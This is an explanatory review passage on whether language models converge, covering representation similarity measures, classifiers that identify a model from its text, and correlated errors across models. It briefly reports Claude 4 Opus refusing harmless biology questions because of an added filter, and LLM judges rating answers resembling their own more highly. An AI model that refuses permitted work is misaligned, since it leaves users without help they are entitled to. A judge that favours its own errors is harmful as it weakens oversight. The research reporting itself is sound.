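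*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests whether chance could explain the increase. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper. Width can raise the chance level of CKA, and depth adds more combinations of layers from which to take the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 combinations, and two with 40 layers have 1,600. To correct for both effects, the paper uses the following calibration:

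1. Calculate the highest score over all combinations of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and calculate the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it is below the threshold.

Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Items had the same neighbours across models, but the distances between them differed. The paper concludes that capable models converge on local neighbourhoods and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

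### Local or global agreement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-word example, the tree for model A links cat to dog, dog to car, car to bus and bus to rose. Model C has the same tree, although the two models agree on only two of the five nearest neighbours.

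On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, the share of links that two trees had in common generally grew with capability, much like neighbour overlap. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose distances differed between the models. Both scores dropped at almost the same rate, and their growth with capability flattened. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

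Shi and colleagues replied in October that spanning trees add less global information than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their own measurements, these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The remaining links matched more often than they would by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improves with size.

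They also showed that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. When the score is a maximum over layers, its threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, but the models may agree most at a different pair. In this invented example, two language models have two layers each, and we compare each layer with one layer of a vision model. For simplicity, we set the threshold equal to the chance level.

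| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: score (chance level) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.05) |
| Layer 2: score (chance level) | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.38 (0.35) |
| Calibrated score, layer 1 only | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Calibrated maximum over both layers | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The larger model is more similar to the vision model at layer 1, and chance does not explain the difference. The calibrated maximum still falls because its threshold comes from the higher chance level at layer 2.

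Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibrating the maximum | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend had the same direction in all four families when CKA was calibrated at a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a firm conclusion about either family.

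How researchers prepare the activations can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling every activation vector to the same length. With this preparation, and after subtracting the chance level, both measures rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ (correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap). When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. This technical choice can therefore reverse even the trend in neighbour overlap, which remained after calibration.

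### Coarse and fine agreement

The number of test items also affects neighbour overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on large test sets, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the size of the test set. The ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog might include various animals in a set of 256 pictures, but only dogs of a similar breed in a set of 16,384, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions in the larger set.

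When Shi and colleagues increased a test set from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell proportionally more, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models' overlap was a larger multiple of chance on the larger set. Overlap was much more stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

Fitted trends from the same test imply that the 64-fold increase in test items lowers overlap by about 91% for vision–language pairs, 58% for pairs of vision models and 4% for pairs of Pythia models with 410 million weights that differ only in their seed. By this measure, the training recipe matters far more than the seed, since runs of one recipe keep nearly all their agreement as the distinctions become finer, while models trained on different kinds of data lose most of theirs.

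These results provide little evidence about whether the strongest current language models are becoming more alike. Most of the evidence on whether similarity is growing comes from comparing language models with vision models, and those language models date from 2022 and 2023. Two language models could both become more similar to vision models while still differing from each other in ways that comparisons based on pictures and their captions don't detect.

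### Similar activations and similar computation

A similarity score can show that, at a particular layer, two models group a set of inputs more similarly than they would by chance, but not how they arrived at that grouping or how later layers use it. Two programs that add the same numbers by different steps would get a perfect score if we compared only their totals.

Low similarity scores can also be misleading. A clock-arithmetic network that uses frequency 1 places 3 o'clock next to 2 and 4, while one that uses frequency 5 places it next to 8 and 10. The two networks have no overlap in the two nearest neighbours of any hour, and the CKA between their arrangements is zero. Yet both add by the same general method and give the same answers.

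Researchers can test more directly whether two models compute alike by altering part of one, making the corresponding change in the other, and checking whether their outputs change in the same way. McCann's account predicts, for example, that a direction that changes the sentiment of one model's text will, once rotated, do the same in another model. In the experiments on Pythia, McCann transferred such directions but did not rotate them, and they disturbed the other models' predictions more than the original model's.

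## Classifiers that identify a language model from its text

Language models differ in wording and layout, and these differences are visible without access to the models' internals. To measure them, researchers collect texts from several models and train a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. The classifier's accuracy on new texts measures how well the models can be told apart. If all the models produced the same texts with the same probabilities, no classifier could do better than chance.

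In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to every model in a group and collected 11,000 texts from each, 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. To make the classifier, they fine-tuned an embedding model (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers) to identify a text's source model from the first 512 tokens.

| Models | Chance | Accuracy |
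|---|---|---|
| Five chat models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3) | 20% | 97.1% |
| Four post-trained open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral) | 25% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four | 25% | 87.3% |
| Four sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 | 25% | 59.8% |

The classifier could tell the base models apart fairly easily, even though they had only gone through pretraining. The main exception was Llama and Qwen. It separated their base versions only 81.7% of the time, but every other pair at least 95.7% of the time. After post-training, its accuracy for Llama and Qwen was 97.8%. This suggests that post-training adds differences, but the results are only roughly comparable because the base models continued web pages, the post-trained models answered questions, and the sampling settings differed.

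Models from the same developer were harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights was 63.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in about three million texts from 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Its classifiers mainly confused closely related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

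### Where the signal lies

To check that the classifier had not merely learned the topics of one set of prompts, Sun and colleagues trained it on answers to one of four prompt collections and tested it on answers to another. For the post-trained open models, accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Length and layout do not explain the result either. Accuracy was 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text.

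They then altered the finished texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Change to the texts | Chat models | Post-trained open models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Remove punctuation and formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Also shuffle the words | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Also shuffle the letters | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Keep only the formatting | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
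| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translate into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarise in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

A classifier can still identify most texts after their words are shuffled. Shuffling destroys grammar and argument but preserves how often each word occurs, so word frequencies alone are enough. A simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was 85.5% accurate on the chat models. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy. Accuracy was low after the letters were shuffled because letter frequencies are nearly the same in all the models.

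Accuracy on the chat models stayed above 90% even after paraphrase or translation changed the words. Some of the signal must therefore lie in what a model chooses to mention, in what order and in how much detail, which Sun and colleagues call semantic content. A paraphrase can also preserve the length and layout of the original, so the test does not fully isolate meaning. Summaries remove more of the detail and structure, and accuracy fell much further on them, though it was still nearly three times chance for the chat models.

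In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of eight model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written an answer. The classifier used several kinds of text feature and was 81.4% accurate on the original answers (chance 12.5%) and 71.9% accurate on full paraphrases. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the opening and closing words from the paraphrases. Surface features that survive paraphrasing therefore provide some of the signal, but not all of it.

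Chat services may use different sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. Sun and colleagues tested whether such settings could explain the high accuracy by generating texts from a single Llama model with different settings and training a classifier to tell the settings apart. Accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6% for pairs of sampling methods (chance 50%) and 37.9% for five temperatures (chance 20%), which determine how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The high accuracy therefore comes mostly from differences in the probabilities themselves.

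A language model's text contains several overlapping clues to its source, so a classifier that loses one can use another. Word frequencies alone are nearly enough to identify the model, and so is whatever remains after translation into Chinese. The accuracies in the table therefore cannot be treated as shares of one total.

### Many small differences add up

A classifier can separate two models well even when they differ only slightly. Suppose that two models, A and B, are equally likely to have written a text. Each word provides some evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B. If A wrote the text, this evidence averages D per word, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' word choices, in nats. When D is small, the variance of the evidence per word is about 2D.

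If the words are independent, the total evidence from n words has an average of nD and a standard deviation of √(2nD). The best possible guess is "A" whenever the total is positive, so its accuracy is approximately

accuracy ≈ Φ(nD / √(2nD)) = Φ(√(nD/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

For example, D is about 0.02 between a model that picks the first of two suitable words 50% of the time and a model that picks it 60% of the time. A reader would hardly notice this difference, but the best possible classifier would identify the source with about 67% accuracy on a 20-word sentence, 76% on 50 words and 99% on 500 words, which is about one page.

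Words in real text are not independent, and a model's habits tend to recur, so later words often repeat earlier evidence. The formula is therefore a guide to how evidence accumulates, not an estimate for any real pair of models. Measured accuracy does rise with text length, though in Sun and colleagues' experiment it levelled off at about 256 tokens. On Modarres and colleagues' most heavily altered texts, accuracy rose from about 22% with the first 50 words to about 50% with the full response.

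Accuracy near 100% is a poor measure of how much signal remains. By the formula, a fall from 99% to 91% requires nD to drop from 10.8 to 3.6, a loss of two thirds of the evidence. The formula covers two-way choices, so it does not apply directly to Sun and colleagues' comparison of five chat models, but the modest fall in accuracy after paraphrasing there could also reflect a large loss of evidence.

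Models also differ more per word when the task leaves them more choice. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on other prompts and tested it on five kinds of task, with 40 prompts for each. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations, but only 35.9% for rewriting a given text and 39.4% for combining given sources. In the last two tasks the prompt supplies most of the content, so the models have fewer acceptable outputs to choose from and their texts are more alike.

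### Attribution of newer models

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of classifier as Sun and colleagues on texts from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from Mistral and Meta, all plain prose of 90 to 220 words. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, they report that it identified the source of 99.56% of new texts (chance would be 20%), slightly more than the 97.1% for the chat models of 2024. Accuracy should have fallen if greater capability made models write alike, though the newer classifier also had about three times as many training texts per model.

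The signal carried over only partly to later releases. The same classifier was 71.98% accurate on three later versions of each model, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. It was 95.04% accurate on patents and technical questions, which were absent from its training data, so a new version changed the signal much more than a new subject did. Ko and colleagues' own method trains a separate imitation of each family and attributes a text to the family whose imitation assigns it the highest probability. This method was 84.30% accurate on the later versions, so much of a family's style persists.

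In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used language models as detectors. They asked each detector who had written a text, without training it for the task or giving it a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026.

| Detector | Names the developer: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Names the developer: texts from eight others |
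|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The three best detectors gave similar descriptions of each developer's style. GPT models hedge their claims and rely on aphorisms. Claude models treat opposing views charitably and end their texts quietly. Gemini models use many adjectives and, in news articles, invent named sources. The detectors also mentioned punctuation habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes.

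Naming the exact model was far harder. Fable 5.2 named the correct one for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The difference probably has more to do with what the detector had learned about each model than with how similar the models are, since its training data could have included little text from the newest ones. Ko and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, learned from thousands of labelled examples of every model it had to recognise.

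These studies show no sign that the leading developers' models have become harder to tell apart. But the tests differ in their texts, candidates and classifiers, and accuracies this close to 100% would barely change if separability fell moderately. In the formula, halving D from 0.04 to 0.02 lowers accuracy on a 500-word text only from 99.9% to 98.7%. A more sensitive test would use the same classifier and the same short texts for every generation. Models' answers can also become more similar, as other research suggests, while their wording remains easy to tell apart.

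### Seeds, recipes and borrowed styles

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three base models that differed only in their random seed. Each had 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and their benchmark scores were similar. The researchers had the models continue the openings of a million web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. It was correct for 46.1% of texts, compared with 33.3% by chance.

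| What differed between the models | Number of models | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, including training data | 6 | 16.7% | 85.0% |
| Size | 3 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 3 | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| Seed | 3 | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 3 | 33.3% | 39.9% |

The seed can be detected from a model's text, but it is much harder to identify than the developer, even though the classifier had a hundred times as many training texts per model as Sun and colleagues' classifier. When Suzuki and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens, runs that differed only in data order or only in starting weights became harder to tell apart as training went on. This agrees with the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in the larger PolyPythias models.

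Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in a model's text. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models three times on the same instructions in different orders, and a classifier was 40.3% accurate at identifying which of the three resulting models wrote a text.

A classifier that sees only finished texts may miss most of the difference between two runs, so low accuracy does not show that the runs are nearly identical. For the largest Delphi models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a disagreement of 0.016 nats per byte between single runs and their pooled prediction. At six bytes per word, that is about 0.1 nats per word, and the divergence between two single runs would be larger. If this figure also held for text that the models generate, someone who could compute both models' probabilities would, according to the formula, reach about 99% accuracy on 100 words. Most of this difference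 depends on the context of each word, so a classifier cannot easily learn it from examples.

Access to internals also makes it easier to tell apart models trained from different seeds. *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that a statistical test on hidden states, a model's internal activations, could distinguish runs with different starting weights even when they had trained on the same data in the same order.

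Developers' choices, such as which text to pretrain on, have much larger effects on style. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell collections of web pages apart. It could also use a language model's output to identify which collection the model was trained on.

Later training can replace much of what pretraining leaves in a model's text, as *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) had already reported for fine-tuning. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the fine-tuning text affected how well a classifier could tell models apart far more than the base model did. When they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). When they fine-tuned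 one copy of the Qwen2.5 base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

The same effect occurs in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. For each of six distilled models with known teachers, Ko and colleagues' method attributed most of the texts to the right teacher. Desai and colleagues' three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of distilling Claude.

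A detector may name a familiar developer when it does not recognise a model, so the attributions alone are weak evidence of distillation. The detectors' explanations are more informative. These explanations mentioned some of Claude's typical traits, such as dry wit, much more often for these two models than for earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly named Moonshot, Kimi's developer, for 77% of the texts by the release before K3.

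Many features of a model's style come from the training recipe rather than the random seed, even though no developer deliberately chose them. Someone at a company chooses the training texts, for example, but probably nobody decides how often the model should write "certainly".

### Differences in conduct

A preference for certain words matters little to most users, but leading models also differ in how they act. One example is what a model does when it does not know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the number of questions as 3,000. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

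hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

This is the share of guesses among all the questions that the model did not get right.

*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Equally knowledgeable models can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 88%, so it answers 352 of the remaining 400 incorrectly and declines 48. The second has a rate of 48%, so it answers 192 incorrectly and declines 208. A user who cannot check the answers would have more reason to trust the second model.

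An overall index can hide most of this difference. The hallucination rate makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so a 40-point gap in the rate changes a model's total by only two points. A low rate doesn't show that a model is capable, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis's *All evaluations* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only 1 billion weights, with the lowest rate, 1%.

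The rate can change quickly between releases from one developer. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro. A change this large suggests that guessing depends mainly on how a developer trains its models, but measuring the seed's effect would require repeating the same training recipe with different seeds.

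Models also differ in what they do when two reasonable aims conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save the company 50% of its IT costs. A model can either follow the instruction or protect the business from a false promise.

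Zhang and colleagues sent the requests to 12 leading models of the time, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For every request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the responses automatically. They calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests met the threshold for substantial disagreement, a standard deviation of 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the count does not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

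For most values, the models' priorities differed by developer. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok on efficiency. For others, such as social equity and business effectiveness, models from the same developer did not share a pattern. At least one difference came from a deliberate choice. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than usual, including harmless ones, because Anthropic had added a separate filter against biological weapons.

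Zhang and colleagues also found differences among five OpenAI models, which share a published specification of how they should behave. The models responded very differently to 26,295 distinct requests. Three language models judged samples of the responses against the specification. All five OpenAI models failed or received an unclear verdict on 5.1% of the requests that divided them, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these cases to principles in the specification that conflict or allow several interpretations. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of responses.

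When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some offered other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the judges found every response compliant. A specification can therefore allow several different responses, much as several predictors can fit the same training data equally well.

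## Shared errors and shared answers among language models

Language models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer to a question, and they often respond alike when a user asks for something original. This can happen even when the models are easy to tell apart by their style. These patterns are the strongest behavioural evidence for convergence.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of accurate models, because two models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. If they are each 50% accurate, both are right on only 25%.

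Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this effect of accuracy:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected value would be a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. The agreement corrected for chance is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same questions.

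Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure in two ways and named the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to all the options. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. With n options per question, expected agreement is

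a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and assign probability 1 to every answer they give. Both are right on 70 questions, exactly one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. On four of those 10, they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Observed | Expected | Score |
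|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| CAPA | 0.74 | 0.653 | 0.25 |

CAPA is lower because the models gave different wrong answers to six of the questions that both missed.

### Similar mistakes in more capable models

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from a public leaderboard, ranging from small Pythia models to Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks overall, and also within all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most Big-Bench Hard tasks.

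The similarity was often modest in absolute terms. In one comparison of models with similar accuracy, CAPA was 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 between their instruction-tuned versions. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

Part of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models could come from confidence. If a model assigns 60% probability to the right option on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0. A training method that makes models more confident can therefore raise their CAPA without making them more alike. The overall trend does not depend on this, because it also appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers.

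To check whether difficulty explained the trend, Goel and colleagues ranked the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher on the hardest questions. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the check does not show whether similarity still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.

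### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used results from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They then used a regression to estimate how each of several characteristics of a pair affected this rate, with the others held fixed. In the table, the effect of accuracy compares two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy with two models of average accuracy.

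| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of higher accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

More accurate models shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer on HELM, but a shared developer or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy on Hugging Face.

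The random baseline is too low if models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose three quarters of all wrong answers to a four-option question fall on one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost the HELM average. The Hugging Face result would require a stronger preference relative to chance, since most of those questions have nine wrong options and one of them would have to receive about 64% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, so accurate models may choose them more often.

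Some pairs of models are probably alike because they share an origin. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Even two models trained separately with the same recipe usually differ more than that.

### Forecasting errors

A study of forecasts appears to show even stronger convergence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.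 Spiro concluded that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise, and cited typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison.

However, subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a correlation by itself. Suppose half the outcomes are yes and two forecasters each pick a random probability between 0 and 1, without reading the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is

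(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared reasoning. The human figures are a fair comparison only if they come from similar yes-or-no questions and were calculated the same way.

Spiro's evidence of a shared bias does not have this problem. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### What else could make errors more alike

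As models improve, a growing share of their errors may come from flawed questions. Suppose mistakes in an answer key cause every model to be marked wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and two equally accurate models make independent errors on the other 95.

| Accuracy on the 95 sound questions | Accuracy on all 100 | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.49 |

Error consistency rises tenfold, even though the models' errors on the sound questions are equally independent in both cases. Questions that are merely very hard can have the same effect.

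Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the similarity reported by Goel and by Kim could come from difficulty. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues then looked for correlations between models that this formula did not explain. Accounting for item difficulty greatly reduced the excess similarity on both leaderboards, and for some pairs of models the excess changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

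This correction can also remove real similarity. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the formula treats those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, and their similarity became visible only when models from other developers were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

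The analysis did not settle whether the HELM models make independent errors. Some similarity remained on Hugging Face. The models formed two clusters that seemed to match their origins, such as developer or model family, and did not match overall accuracy or subject.

Shared training data could also explain why errors become more alike. Developers of strong models may use much of the same web text, buy similar instruction data or train on a competitor's outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, but this does not rule out shared data. The convergence would then be real, but it would result from similar training rather than from greater capability alone.

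Retraining experiments separate these causes better. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, larger models disagreed less in absolute terms, but a larger share of their remaining error was specific to each run. Goel and colleagues found roughly the opposite trend. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that what developers have in common, including their tests, explains at least part of the shared error.

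### Measurements on newer models

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a group of 15 models from nine developers, the average correlation between two models' errors on MMLU-Pro was 0.40 for models from the same developer and 0.38 for models from different developers. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.46. Sharing a developer therefore made little difference to how much two models' errors overlapped.

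Chen also compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, so models from different developers share many errors, but far fewer than one model repeats across its own answers. Combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate, on average, than combining three answers from the best one.

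A whole group of models can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs would predict. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 models in a larger group were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, because a program checked the final answers and no model scored above 83.6%.

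Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. At least one model chose the right option on each of 79 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. When Chen removed the options, every model got the same 10 questions wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random, the chance that all would miss a given question is less than one in a million.

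*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On the RewardBench test, the errors of frontier judges from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier judges and weaker open-weight judges was only 0.07.

Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the figure for the frontier judges. This is evidence that difficulty isn't the explanation, but the adjustment was based on which items were hard for the open-weight judges. It could miss items that only strong judges get wrong, or items where the strong judges are right and the official label is wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* does not settle the cause.

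Shared errors matter when models check each other's work, because a judge cannot catch a mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and, after controlling for accuracy, found that each gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

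### The same ideas

Multiple-choice tests allow only a few answers, which leaves little room for originality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

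Some responses also shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. Most responses to "Write a metaphor about time" fell into two groups on a two-dimensional map, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and objected that the similarity scores lacked a suitable baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible responses to the same request will score much higher because they share a topic and format. They therefore measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

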